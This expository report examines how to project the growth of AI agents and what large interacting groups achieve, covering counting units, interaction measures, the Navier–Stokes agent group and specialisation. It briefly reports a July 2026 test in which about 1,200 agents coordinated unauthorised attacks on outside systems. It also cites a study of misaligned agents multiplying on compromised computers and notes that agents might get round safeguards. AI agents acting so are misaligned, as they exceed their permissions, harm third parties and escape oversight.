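# Projecting the growth of interacting specialised AI systems, from a few to very many

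## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a computer program that works towards a goal in many steps, such as looking things up, running other software and reacting to the results. Developers increasingly run agents in groups that divide a task and exchange results. Forecasters want to know how many agents there will be in a few years, and what very many of them could do together that a few cannot. Both questions require extrapolating from small numbers of agents to very large ones.

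Controlled experiments on joint work reach about a thousand agents. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, ran groups of up to 1,024 on a single programming task. Projections involve far larger numbers. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. The market research firm IDC expects 2.2 billion active agents worldwide in 2030, according to a Chinese news item from TMTPost, *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个*.

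Groups of more than a thousand agents exist, but they offer weaker evidence about joint work. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes roughly 10,000 agents working at once on a famous question about fluid motion. It does not compare them with a smaller group on the same problem, so it is unclear how much the extra agents added. The simulations in *Indirect tipping* (2026) also go up to 10,000 agents, but these agents settle on a shared convention (such as "Green" or "Red") and produce nothing together.

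The gap between a thousand and a billion is partly due to people counting different things. Zhan and colleagues counted agents cooperating on one task, while Li and Bye counted the agents that the hardware could run at once, whether or not any of them exchange messages.

### From a model to a group of agents

Suppose a town council wants a ten-page report on its flood defences and gives the job to three agents. One researches, one writes, and one checks the draft against the sources.

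All three run on a model, which is a very large set of numbers that turns input, such as text, into output. Developers set those numbers by training: the model processes many examples while a program adjusts the numbers to improve the output. Running the trained model is called inference, which produces every sentence of the flood report. Training and inference compete for the same chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that about 44 per cent of OpenAI's computing capacity went to inference and the rest to training and experiments.

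Models read and write text in tokens, units a little shorter on average than an English word. Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute and converts an eight-hour day of thought to about 240,000 tokens, or roughly 1.3 tokens per word. If the flood report has 4,000 words, it is about 5,200 tokens long, though the agents will process many times that number while reading sources and trying out drafts. Forecasters can also use token counts to express AI output as labour. A human-equivalent worker is the amount of output they judge equal to one person's working day, on tasks the AI can do at all.

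A model by itself takes an input and returns an output. Developers make an agent by putting the model in a loop. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines this loop formally. The agent keeps a history, which at first holds only the task. The model selects an action based on that history, the environment returns a result, and the agent adds both to the history before the model selects again. Most actions are tool use, in which the model writes a request ("search for the 2019 flood survey"), ordinary software carries it out, and the result comes back as more text. The council's researching agent might repeat this loop two hundred times before it has enough to pass on.

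An agent at work is a running session. The council's three agents can be three sessions of one model, much as three clerks can have the same spreadsheet program open. The number of models is therefore a very poor guide to the number of agents. Epoch AI projects that by 2030 only tens to hundreds of models will exceed a training threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. These are the very largest models, and a single one could be running in millions of sessions. The number of concurrent agents is the number of sessions running at the same instant, which can be lower than the number a job uses. If the writer has to wait for the research and the checker for the draft, the council uses three agents but never runs more than one at a time.

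The checker's role often comes from its tools, data or instructions rather than its model. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the model as the engine of an AI system, and the system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters. A specialised system is an AI system whose training, tools, data or instructions fit it to a narrow range of work. The council's checker, for example, might have a library of official flood records, an instruction to question every figure, and no permission to edit. Roles can also form without anyone assigning them. Zhan and colleagues gave every agent the same model and almost the same instructions, but in the larger groups some agents still settled into particular jobs, such as merging the work of others.

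The three agents form a multi-agent system because they exchange information while working on a shared task. Often another agent, called the orchestrator, divides the council's request, hands the parts to the others and combines what they return. Most of the commercial products that Zhan and colleagues review work this way. Their own design has no orchestrator. Each agent reads a shared record, claims a piece of the job, tests its result and then merges it into the common work. Both arrangements have a coordination cost, meaning the time and computing used for messages, waiting, duplicated effort and merging. For example, some of the checker's work is wasted if the writer has already rewritten the paragraph it returns.

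### Two extrapolations

If ten thousand councils each set up a trio like this one, there would be 30,000 agents, but no group would have more than three members. A single council could also put 30,000 agents on its ten-page report. The number of agents would be the same, but nobody would expect the same outcome, and most of the agents working on that one report would probably have little to do.

A projection of the head-count extrapolates over time, from the number of agents now to the number in 2028 or 2030, using data on chip shipments, sales and surveys of use. Projecting the collective result instead means extrapolating over group size, from what three or a hundred agents achieve together to what a million would achieve. The evidence for this has to come from experiments that vary the size of the group or the way it works.

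Good evidence about how many systems there will be therefore doesn't show what they will achieve together. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of multi-agent system, holding tools, instructions and computing budget equal. The change in performance ranged from a gain of 80.8 per cent on a financial task that divides easily to a loss of 70.0 per cent on a planning task whose steps depend on one another. Adding agents can thus make the result worse even when the forecast of their number is correct. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, limits on how much research can proceed in parallel could hold progress back.

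### Growth rates and the edge of the measurements

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Zhan and colleagues covered the range from one agent to 1,024, which is about three orders of magnitude, or ten doublings. Going from 1,024 to Li and Bye's 1.9 billion adds a little over six more orders of magnitude, or about twenty-one doublings. Counted in doublings, the unmeasured range is about twice as long as the measured one.

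Growth is usually measured by the yearly growth factor, the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. If there are *N*<sub>0</sub> agents today and the factor is *g*, there will be *N*<sub>0</sub> × *g*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. The doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln *g*. IDC's forecast, as TMTPost gives it, has 28.6 million active agents in 2025, 79.4 million in 2026 and 2,216 million in 2030. The number multiplies by about 28 from 2026 to 2030, so the yearly growth factor is the fourth root of 28, or about 2.3. China's count would grow somewhat faster, from 4.95 million in 2026 to 197 million in 2030, according to TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026).

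| Forecast | From | To | Growth factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2025–2026 (TMTPost) | 28.6 million | 79.4 million | 2.8 | 8 months |
| World, 2026–2030 (TMTPost) | 79.4 million | 2,216 million | 2.3 | 10 months |
| China, 2026–2030 (TechNode) | 4.95 million | 197 million | 2.5 | 9 months |

IDC evidently expects growth to slow after 2026. If the first year's growth factor of 2.8 held until 2030, the world total would reach about 4.7 billion, more than double the published figure. Over four years of compounding, the difference between a yearly factor of 2.3 and one of 2.8 matters more than most of the other details in the forecast.

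Interpolation means estimating within the range of one's measurements, and extrapolation means estimating beyond it. Zhan and colleagues have results for 128 agents and for 1,024, so an estimate for 500 is interpolation, with a measurement on either side to constrain it. An extrapolated estimate has measurements on one side only, and they may constrain it very little. In an invented example, readers mark the flood report out of 100, and it scores 40 with one agent, about 45 with two and 50 with four. One rule that fits these marks is that each doubling of the number of agents adds five points. Another is that the score can never exceed 60, and every two doublings halve its distance from that limit. The rules agree to within a point at one, two and four agents, but at 1,024 agents the first gives a score of 90 and the second 59.

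Forecasters who continue trends know this, and the careful ones say what would break the trend. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth in computing, investment, data, hardware and energy can plausibly continue to 2030. It lists the most credible causes of a departure as a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in how AI is developed, for example if AI took over much of the research. Other projections calculate a number from separate estimates instead of continuing a curve. Li and Bye multiply the number of processors that projected memory chip shipments would allow by the number of agents each processor could run, without using any past count of agents.

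### The argument from few to many

The head-count and the collective result together form an argument that people often leave implicit. The argument is that small groups of agents already do useful joint work and there will soon be vastly more agents, so together they will do vastly more. It has five premises.

1. *Observers can count the systems consistently.* A count of concurrent sessions, a count of agents active on a given day and a count of human-equivalent workers can all describe the same machines. A session that never stops runs for 168 hours a week, a little over four times a full-time employee's hours, and so Li and Bye's 1.9 billion agents match the working hours of 8 billion people. A trend means something only if the unit stays the same from start to finish.

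2. *The systems will be specialised and connected, and not idle copies.* The council's trio is useful because its members do different jobs and pass work along. The engineer Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a great many services, each with a bounded task, has the same shape on a far larger scale. A million sessions waiting for instructions, or a million answering the same question, would not.

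3. *There will be chips to run the systems and work for them to do.* Hardware sets a ceiling on the number of agents, and demand decides how much of that capacity people use. Li and Bye themselves leave open whether demand will keep pace or the new chips will produce a glut of agents.

4. *Results measured in small groups carry over to large ones.* Suppose a second researching agent improves the flood report by some amount. The argument requires that there be a rule connecting that gain with the gain from the thousandth agent or the millionth, and that experiments on small groups can reveal it. The rule may well include diminishing returns. What it cannot do is change, unannounced, somewhere beyond the largest group anyone has tested.

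5. *Nothing new in kind appears on the way.* Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, use the word emergence for behaviour of a whole system that differs in quality from the behaviour of its parts, and give the example of an ant colony beside a single ant. Such behaviour could help, if interacting agents became better at research, or do harm, if they learned to get round their safeguards. In both cases a forecast that only scaled up what three agents do would miss it.

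A projection of the number of agents depends on only three of the five premises, those about consistent counting, chips and work. Claims about what the agents achieve together depend on all five. If results from small groups don't carry over to large ones, a projection of two billion agents is no less likely to come true. If chip production stalls, the experiments on a thousand agents remain as sound as before, but there are fewer large groups they could apply to.

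## What counts as one AI system, and what counts as interaction

A programmer asks a coding assistant why a large program has started to crash. The assistant works on the problem for an hour, and for ten minutes of that hour it also runs 100 subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its job. Each subagent reads a different part of the code and reports back. The programmer has used 101 AI systems, or one, or about two, depending on the unit of counting. Published figures for the number of agents also use different units, so it matters which one a forecaster has chosen.

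### Four ways to count the same hour

Li and Bye count running sessions. By this count, the programmer has 101 agents during the ten minutes, if the assistant keeps reading reports while its subagents work, and one during the other fifty. The average is about 18 over the hour and less than one over the whole day. A session count is therefore clear only if readers know what period it covers and whether it is a peak, an average or the total number started. Li and Bye avoid this problem by assuming every session runs continuously.

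A configured agent is a combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions that someone has saved for a particular kind of work. It is active on a given day if it carries out at least one task that day. The programmer's assistant counts as one, however long it works. Its subagents usually add nothing to the count, because the assistant creates them on the spot and nobody saves them. If the programmer had saved a "code reader" and a "test runner", and the assistant had run fifty copies of each, the count would be three: the assistant, the code reader and the test runner. The unit suits companies that sell or manage agents, since it is close to what their customers set up. The count is also easy to inflate, for example by including agents that were registered but never used, which may help to explain why commercial head-counts differ by a factor of about a thousand.

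Crawley and Tanaka (2026) define a unit for a different purpose in *Ecology of AI Agents*, which studies how a population of misaligned agents (agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend) might grow by setting up more agents on computers they have broken into. Their unit is one active AI system with a specified model, tools, resource budget and way of recording its memory and activity. An agent and the subagents it directs count as one unit if they all work together as a single system. Machines, running programs and individual requests to a model don't count separately, and moving or restarting a system doesn't add to the count. By this rule, the assistant and its 100 subagents count as one unit.

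Crawley and Tanaka count a new system only if it can help to add further ones, so a coding assistant that cannot set up other independent systems is strictly outside their population. For general purposes one can drop that condition and keep the rule about controllers and subagents, but one must still judge what acts as one system. A practical test is to stop the controller. If the subagents stop too, there was only one system, but if fifty of them keep their own memory and budget and go on to find new tasks, fifty systems remain. Crawley and Tanaka also hold the mix of configurations fixed as the population grows, so that they can reason about an average unit. A population that became more specialised as it grew would break that assumption.

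Counting human-equivalent workers measures labour, regardless of how many programs do the work. The assistant and its subagents ran for a total of 1,060 minutes, or about 2.2 eight-hour days. Li and Bye also convert by hours, but caution that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of the work varies. Converting by tokens would give a different result. If each of the hundred subagents wrote 50 tokens a second, together they would produce 3 million tokens, or 12.5 days of human thought at Epoch AI's rate. A manager who knows that a good engineer would have found the fault in half a day might value the work at half a day.

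| Unit | Count for the coding job | What would change the count |
|---|---|---|
| Running session | 101 at the peak, about 18 on average over the hour | More subagents, or longer runs |
| Configured agent active that day | 1 | Saving the subagents as agents in their own right |
| Self-standing unit | 1 | Subagents that carry on without the controller |
| Human-equivalent worker | 2.2 days' work, by hours | Converting by tokens or by the value of the result |

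The differences grow with scale. Suppose a million programmers each have their own assistant and give it one such job a day, with the jobs spread evenly over 24 hours. Counting every session started gives 101 million agents a day. The average number of concurrent sessions is about 740,000, the number of configured agents is one million, and the labour is equivalent to that of 2.2 million human workers. Only about 42,000 self-standing units are running at any moment. All of these figures are correct, but the highest is more than two thousand times the lowest.

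The choice of unit also affects the trend. If the assistants start using 200 subagents instead of 100, the average number of concurrent sessions almost doubles, while the numbers of configured agents and self-standing units stay the same. A forecaster who compared this year's configured agents with next year's sessions could therefore find very large growth even if there were no new customers. Sessions are the right unit for questions about chips, because each one takes up computing capacity. They are also the most useful starting point for questions about what a group achieves together, but only with a description of how the sessions are connected.

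### Degrees of interaction

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) represents the connections in a group as a table with one row and one column for each agent. An entry of 0 means that two agents exchange no messages, +1 marks a friendly tie, and −1 marks an unfriendly one, across which agents are less inclined to trust what they read. A group of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, and any number of them may be connected. The table covers only exchanges during the work, so a description of the group must also state whether somebody combines the results afterwards and whether the agents all work for the same owner.

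Copies running side by side do not interact. If 100 programmers each put a question to the same assistant, 100 sessions run and every entry between them is 0. This can be tested by stopping fifty sessions and checking whether the results of the other fifty change. If they don't, the total value is the sum of the values of the individual sessions, and a projection needs only the number of sessions and their average value. It is also worth measuring how often the copies make the same mistake, which doesn't affect the separate programmers but matters a great deal once someone combines the answers.

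Pooling at the end adds a single step. The 100 subagents work alone, and the assistant then picks one of their answers, takes a vote or merges the reports. One should measure separately how often at least one agent has the right answer and how often the selection finds it. If each of 100 agents had an independent 5 per cent chance of locating the fault, at least one would succeed more than 99 times in 100. But if the assistant then picked an answer at random, the final answer would be right only 5 per cent of the time. Most of the value of a large pool can therefore depend on the selection step, which is separate from the number of agents.

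Agents that exchange messages while they work can change what the others do next. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) built an organisation of such agents, in which a chief agent can hire up to eight specialists. The chief writes a role for each, such as "Data Engineer", and the agents share files and a message board. For each channel on the board, an agent can choose to receive every post in full, receive a short extract with a pointer, or mute the channel and receive only posts that address it by name. The sender gets a receipt showing how many colleagues received the post and in what form.

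The number of messages sent can greatly overstate the number that agents read. Better measures of interaction are the number of messages delivered, the share of working time spent on communication, and how often an agent changes course after reading. El and colleagues recorded such changes directly. In their standard set-up, 32 agents vote on a question, exchange short arguments and vote again over eight rounds. With two of the four models tested, initial majorities weakened or switched sides in as many as 11 or 12 per cent of groups. On mathematics questions, a wrong majority became right more often than the reverse.

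Even a message that changes an agent's conclusion may not improve the result. The best test is to give the same agents the same amount of computing but no way to exchange messages. Zarov and colleagues come close to this by comparing their organisation with eight independent attempts followed by selection. Average scores across 12 benchmarks were similar, but the researchers estimated from the course of the work that the organisation needed only a little over half the time. For that model and those tasks, messages seem to have made the work faster without improving the answers, so a projection that assumed both gains would count the benefit twice.

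When agents of different owners trade or compete, it also matters whose goals they serve. El and colleagues give the example of personal assistants that negotiate purchases or divide shared resources on behalf of their users. A message may then be an offer or a bluff, and an improvement for one owner can be a loss for another. A researcher would record the number of separate owners, the deals concluded, the prices, and how each owner fares compared with making no deal. Messages alone are an unreliable measure of interaction, because a hundred agents bidding for the same flat affect one another strongly through the price even if they never exchange a word.

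Real systems often combine several of these arrangements. The programmer's 100 subagents only pool their results, but the assistant may then trade with a cloud company's agent for more computing time. Reporting the degree of interaction for each link is therefore safer than calling the whole system "interacting".

### The Navier–Stokes group

OpenAI's 10,000 agents are the largest reported group working on a single intellectual problem. In September 2026 the company set agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars per solution. According to OpenAI, the agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and message others in their own group. For the Navier–Stokes problem, staff asked some groups to prove that the motion of a fluid always remains smooth and others to prove that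 it can break down.

Meanwhile, a group of nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related question about fluids without viscosity, the resistance that makes honey flow more slowly than water. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them this solution. Its staff also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them to others. The successful group found its answer about 88 hours after the first agents started.

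Agents within a group exchanged messages during the work. People at OpenAI set up and guided repeated pooling between groups. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs. If each message went to one recipient, the messages could have connected at most about 5 per cent of those pairs. Posts on a shared board could have connected many more pairs, but OpenAI does not explain how the messages were delivered.

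All the agents ran on the same internal model, which OpenAI replaced with a further trained version during the effort. OpenAI reports no specialist roles. The groups received different instructions about which version to attack and were encouraged to try different approaches, but this variety is little evidence of whether individual agents did different jobs. The count also depends on the unit. There were about 10,000 running sessions, but if the group acted as one system, it counts as a single unit under Crawley and Tanaka's rule.

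The 100 agents on the simpler question used about 5,000 agent-hours, while the 10,000 on the harder one used at most 880,000, and probably fewer, since agents joined along the way. These figures can't replace a comparison on a single problem, because the questions differed and the larger group had the smaller one's solution to build on.

There is also some doubt about exactly what the group achieved. OpenAI claims to have shown that a fluid at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. After the agents had finished, another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours writing a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the Lean code with the written paper and found they do not match. For example, one estimate in the paper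 needs four additional derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. The Lean code also uses a substantially different argument for a bound involving pressure.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but take no position on whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. If so, the software-checked proof may come partly from GPT-6 Astra's later work, and it would be a mistake to credit all of it to the 10,000 agents.

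The Clay Mathematics Institute has worded its statements carefully. In September, its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled, and in December its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still referred to "claims" and defended an unhurried evaluation. According to a BBC report relayed in UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, mathematicians had not yet verified OpenAI's solution as confidently as a more recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

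Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on 20 November. Their fluid needs no outside force. Five days later, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the formal statement matched the real problem. For an argument about group size, it is reasonable to conclude that OpenAI's system very probably produced a correct theorem, but the written proof and the contribution of each part of the system are less certain.

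### Larger numbers with weaker connections

Anthropic's internal platform runs about 30,000 agents at a time, three times as many as the Navier–Stokes group. This is a platform total, so it doesn't show how many of the agents share a task. About 300 programmers would reach it if each one's assistant had started 100 subagents. Repeated counts would be good evidence of growth in the number of sessions, but learning anything about joint work would also require a breakdown by task and a record of which agents exchanged what.

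Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, soon advertised about 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz gained access to the site's database and found about 17,000 human owners behind them, or nearly 90 accounts per owner on average. An account is at best a configured agent, and it may never have been active after the day it was registered. The site brings together agents of different owners, which is rare among the large groups. But posting and replying are much weaker evidence of interaction than completing a job or a deal, and people may have written some of the posts.

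The largest number comes from OASIS, a 2024 research simulation of social networks such as X and Reddit, with up to one million users. Language models played the users, each with its own profile, and chose whether to post, follow or like. The program activated only some users at each step, so a million users did not require a million sessions at once. The profiles gave users different interests rather than different jobs, and the researchers wanted to reproduce human behaviour such as the spread of rumours. OASIS showed early on that a simulation could include a very large population, but it did not measure what a million agents could produce together.

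Agents also interact in ways that nobody planned. During an OpenAI test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents shared a message board and coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems. Crawley and Tanaka cite this incident as a reason to study whole populations of agents.

A large total number of agents can also come from many small groups. El and colleagues simulated more than 10,000 communities, usually of 32 agents each. Together these had over 300,000 agent slots, but no messages passed between communities. Simulating many communities makes the averages more reliable, but the evidence is still mostly about groups of 32.

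| Group | Number | Specialised? | Interacting? | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes group | About 10,000 concurrent agents | No roles reported | Messages within the group, pooling between groups | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's internal platform | About 30,000 agents at a time | Not known | Not known | Anthropic |
| Moltbook | About 1.5 million accounts, 17,000 owners | Not known | Posts and replies across owners | The site (accounts), Wiz (owners) |
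| OASIS | Up to 1 million simulated users | Different profiles, no division of work | Posts, follows and likes | Its developers |
| *Physics of Agents* | Over 10,000 groups, usually of 32 | Different expertise or opinions | Messages within each group | El and colleagues |
| *Avalon-M1* | Up to 9 agents | Assigned roles | Messages and shared files | Zarov and colleagues |

### Which groups can inform a projection

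A projection about interacting specialists needs data on groups whose members do different jobs and exchange information while they work. The data must cover more than one group size, or at least include a comparison with agents working alone. The organisations in *Avalon-M1* meet these requirements, but they have at most nine members. The experiments by Zhan and colleagues extend to 1,024 agents, though only some of them specialised. These two studies are the most useful starting points for extrapolation, but their tasks differ too much to fit a single curve to both.

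The Navier–Stokes group is one observation beyond that range. It is strong evidence that 10,000 agents can work on one problem without descending into confusion. We could estimate a rate of improvement from it only if OpenAI gave groups of 100 and 1,000 agents the same problem, model and initial hints.

A projection of concurrent sessions should include Anthropic's 30,000 agents, provided that later counts use the same definition. A projection of registered agents could include Moltbook's accounts, but a forecaster should not add them to the sessions. OASIS belongs to the history of simulation. All these groups together total well over a million, but most of them are simulated users and social-media accounts, and the largest group with a documented division of labour has only about a thousand members.

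## Many specialised systems or many copies of one

A hospital that wants a thousand agents can build a thousand different ones, for scans, prescriptions, bills and so on, or run one general model in a thousand sessions and give each session a different job. Both count as a thousand agents, but the argument from few to many assumes that the systems are specialised, and the first set is much more specialised than the second.

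### Drexler's services

The case for a population of specialists is older than today's agents. Drexler (2019) set it out in full in *Reframing Superintelligence*, under the name "comprehensive AI services". He describes bounded services such as translation, engineering design and building new services. Together they could eventually do everything a single all-purpose agent could, which would leave little reason to build that agent.

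Drexler compares AI development to human organisations such as a chemical company, which needs organic chemists, engineers, accountants and people who deal with customers. They can train at the same time, because most of what the chemist learns doesn't depend on what the accountant learns. At work, they seldom need each other's detailed knowledge. Drexler expects AI to develop in a similar way, with separate training for loosely related fields and diminishing returns from stretching one system across all of them.

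A large collection of services is useful only if each request reaches the right one. Drexler suggests representing every task and every service as a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map with very many dimensions. Similar tasks lie close together, and software looks for the services nearest to a new request. Broader services cover larger areas of the map. If a request lands in an empty area, it goes to a slower and more expensive service that builds a new one. In 2019, Drexler cited a method that finds a hundred near neighbours among more than ten million positions within milliseconds. The nearest service may still do the job badly. Drexler presents the map as a promising design but does not test it at that scale.

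In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), an early reader who had discussed the idea with Drexler several times thought it important but was sceptical about many of the conclusions.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) apply similar reasoning to present-day agents. They suggest that general ability, meaning the ability to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear in a network of narrower agents. In their example, four agents write a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One finds news and company filings, one extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, one runs code to analyse the trends, and the fourth hands out the work and writes the summary.

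This example may not need four different systems. A single model with tools for searching, reading documents and running code could do every part. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents in a network may be copies of one model, and they count this as an advantage because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. Their hypothesis therefore doesn't settle how many different models there will be.

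### Weights, tools and roles

Developers can fit an agent to a narrow job in three ways. They can change its weights (the numbers in the model that are set during training), usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. They can leave the weights alone and give the agent particular tools, data and permissions. Or they can change only its role, by telling it to act as an economist or a critic.

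The difference matters most when the model is wrong about something. Suppose the model behind the council's flood report has learned that a "hundred-year flood" happens once every hundred years. The term means a flood with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any given year, so the chance of at least one in thirty years is about 26 per cent. If the writer and the checker differ only in their instructions, the checker will probably miss the mistake. A checker with a library of official guidance may look up the definition and correct it. A checker that runs on an independently trained model may never have learned the wrong definition. Fine-tuning is less certain to help, because a fine-tuned model keeps much of what the original model learned.

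Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), philosophers at the University of Pennsylvania, argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that scientific breakthroughs are more likely to come from diverse groups of agents than from one superintelligent agent. In their related classification, agents can differ through randomness in their output, a perspective given in their instructions, or the data and design of the underlying model. One of their historical examples is the cause of stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and most researchers went on blaming stomach acid. A few dissenters kept pursuing the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be correct. If every researcher had reasoned the same way, they might all have dropped it.

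Singer and Garzino Demo base their case on the history of science and on mathematical models of research communities, not on experiments that compare mixed groups of AI models with copies of one. They think that instructions alone can produce some of the benefits of diversity, but warn that if a model's training data left out a particular chemical interaction, a critic running on the same model will probably overlook it too. These claims are compatible because instructions can make agents look in different places without supplying knowledge that the model lacks.

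Specialisation can also happen inside a single model. Drexler points to a 2017 translation system in which one component sends pieces of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks, called experts. During training, the experts came to specialise in different features of language without anyone assigning those roles. Drexler takes this as evidence that division of labour is efficient. Singer and Garzino Demo object that the experts in such models train together towards one goal and share the same blind spots. Either way, thousands of experts inside one model are still one system, so efficient division of labour doesn't have to increase the number of systems.

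### Five reasons to expect specialists, and their limits

Division of labour raises output among people partly because each person must spend years learning a trade. Once a model has learned chemistry and accounting, every copy can do both. Drexler thought that similar limits would apply to machines, and observed that image classification and translation still used separate networks. General models now do both. Copies can also divide labour among themselves, and Zhan and colleagues saw roles emerge among nearly identical agents. The value of dividing work is therefore a good reason to expect many sessions, but a weak reason to expect many different models.

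Cost is a better reason. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the most capable models are far too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Liang (2025), in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, sees AI developing in two directions, towards ever larger general models and towards small models for particular fields, which cost much less to run. Neither publication measures the saving, and Liang works for the chip designer MediaTek, which stands to gain if people run small models on their own devices.

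Whether a specialist saves money also depends on how often people use it. In an invented example, a general model costs 2 cents per task and a specialist costs 0.5 cents, but the specialist also costs $30,000 to build and test. It pays for itself after 2 million tasks. If the general model's price falls to 0.7 cents, the specialist needs 15 million tasks, which many narrow markets will never reach. Tomašev and colleagues expect that specialists may remain slightly cheaper even if general models become much cheaper, but a slight saving per task may not cover the cost of building them.

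An agent can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Liang notes that a longer window usually improves reasoning and recall but needs considerably more computing and memory. Splitting a long job among several agents gets round the limit. But the agents can all be copies of one system, each reading a different part of the text, and longer windows make splitting less necessary.

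Separate ownership of data is harder to overcome. Walsh's *Who will own the AI agent economy?* reports that Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab expects every person, company, car and fridge to have its own agent, perhaps trillions in total. In one of his examples, a woman in rural India who is at risk of diabetes wants to visit a festival. Her agent buys a train ticket, negotiates a price for a hotel near a clinic, and arranges a suitable menu. Even with a better model, she would have good reason to keep her medical details from the hotel's agent, and the hotel to keep its lowest price from hers.

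This is a reason to expect many agents with different data and permissions, but they may not run on different models, because the woman and the hotel could rent the same one. Raskar himself thinks that nine out of ten possible paths lead to agents consolidated under corporate control. His figure of trillions is a vision rather than a calculated estimate, and he doesn't know whether it will take ten years or two.

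The last reason is that newcomers can enter narrow markets. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but many can adapt an existing one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found a growing group of developers who fine-tune and repackage models that others have trained. These newcomers add to the variety of systems while depending on the same base models.

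General models keep taking over work that used to need a specialist. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues supported their case by noting that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours or more. METR, the organisation behind that measure, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time. If a company builds a specialised system for half-day jobs, the next general model may do them unaided.

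This is a serious problem for predictions of many separately trained specialists, but less of one for Drexler's services, because he never required a narrow service to have narrow knowledge. A translation service could have extensive knowledge of chemistry and history but only translate. A general model with one task and limited permissions fits his description well. The most likely outcome is therefore a modest number of general models and a very large number of agents that differ in their tools, data and instructions.

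### What people build and download

The number of models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, overstates how many specialised systems it holds, because some of them are copies of others. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, counted 1.86 million models there and traced their family trees. Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct offspring, five were fine-tuned models and 13 were quantised copies. Quantised copies are no more specialised than the original, since they store the same weights less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware.

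Laufer and colleagues also compared the recorded traits of related models, such as their languages, licences and tasks. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Developers apparently tend to make similar changes, such as dropping other languages in favour of English. The comparison covers descriptions of the models, not their behaviour, but it gives little support to the idea of a million separate niches.

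The family trees are incomplete. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses data with about 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child models, but *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports that more than 60 per cent of models on the site lacked information about their ancestry. A model with no recorded parent looks like an original, so counts based on these records probably far overstate the number of independent origins.

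Most of the models also get few downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that 851,000 of 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6 per cent of downloads, which leaves 2.4 per cent for the other million or so. A sample of 2,875 popular models, about 0.15 per cent of the total, accounted for almost half. But even the most downloaded model had a share of only about 3 per cent, and developers outside the top twenty increased their combined share from about 20 per cent to more than half.

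More recent figures for language models point towards concentration. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open models, whose weights anyone can download. The share of new adaptations based on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent by February 2026. The two studies are compatible, because Longpre and colleagues included models for images and speech and their data ended in August 2025. They had already seen signs of a new consolidation around Qwen and another Chinese developer, DeepSeek.

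Lambert and Brand also found that models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about 75 per cent of downloads. This fits the argument about cost, but small models are not necessarily specialists. Six small general models from the Qwen3 series had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the tracked models of six other developers combined.

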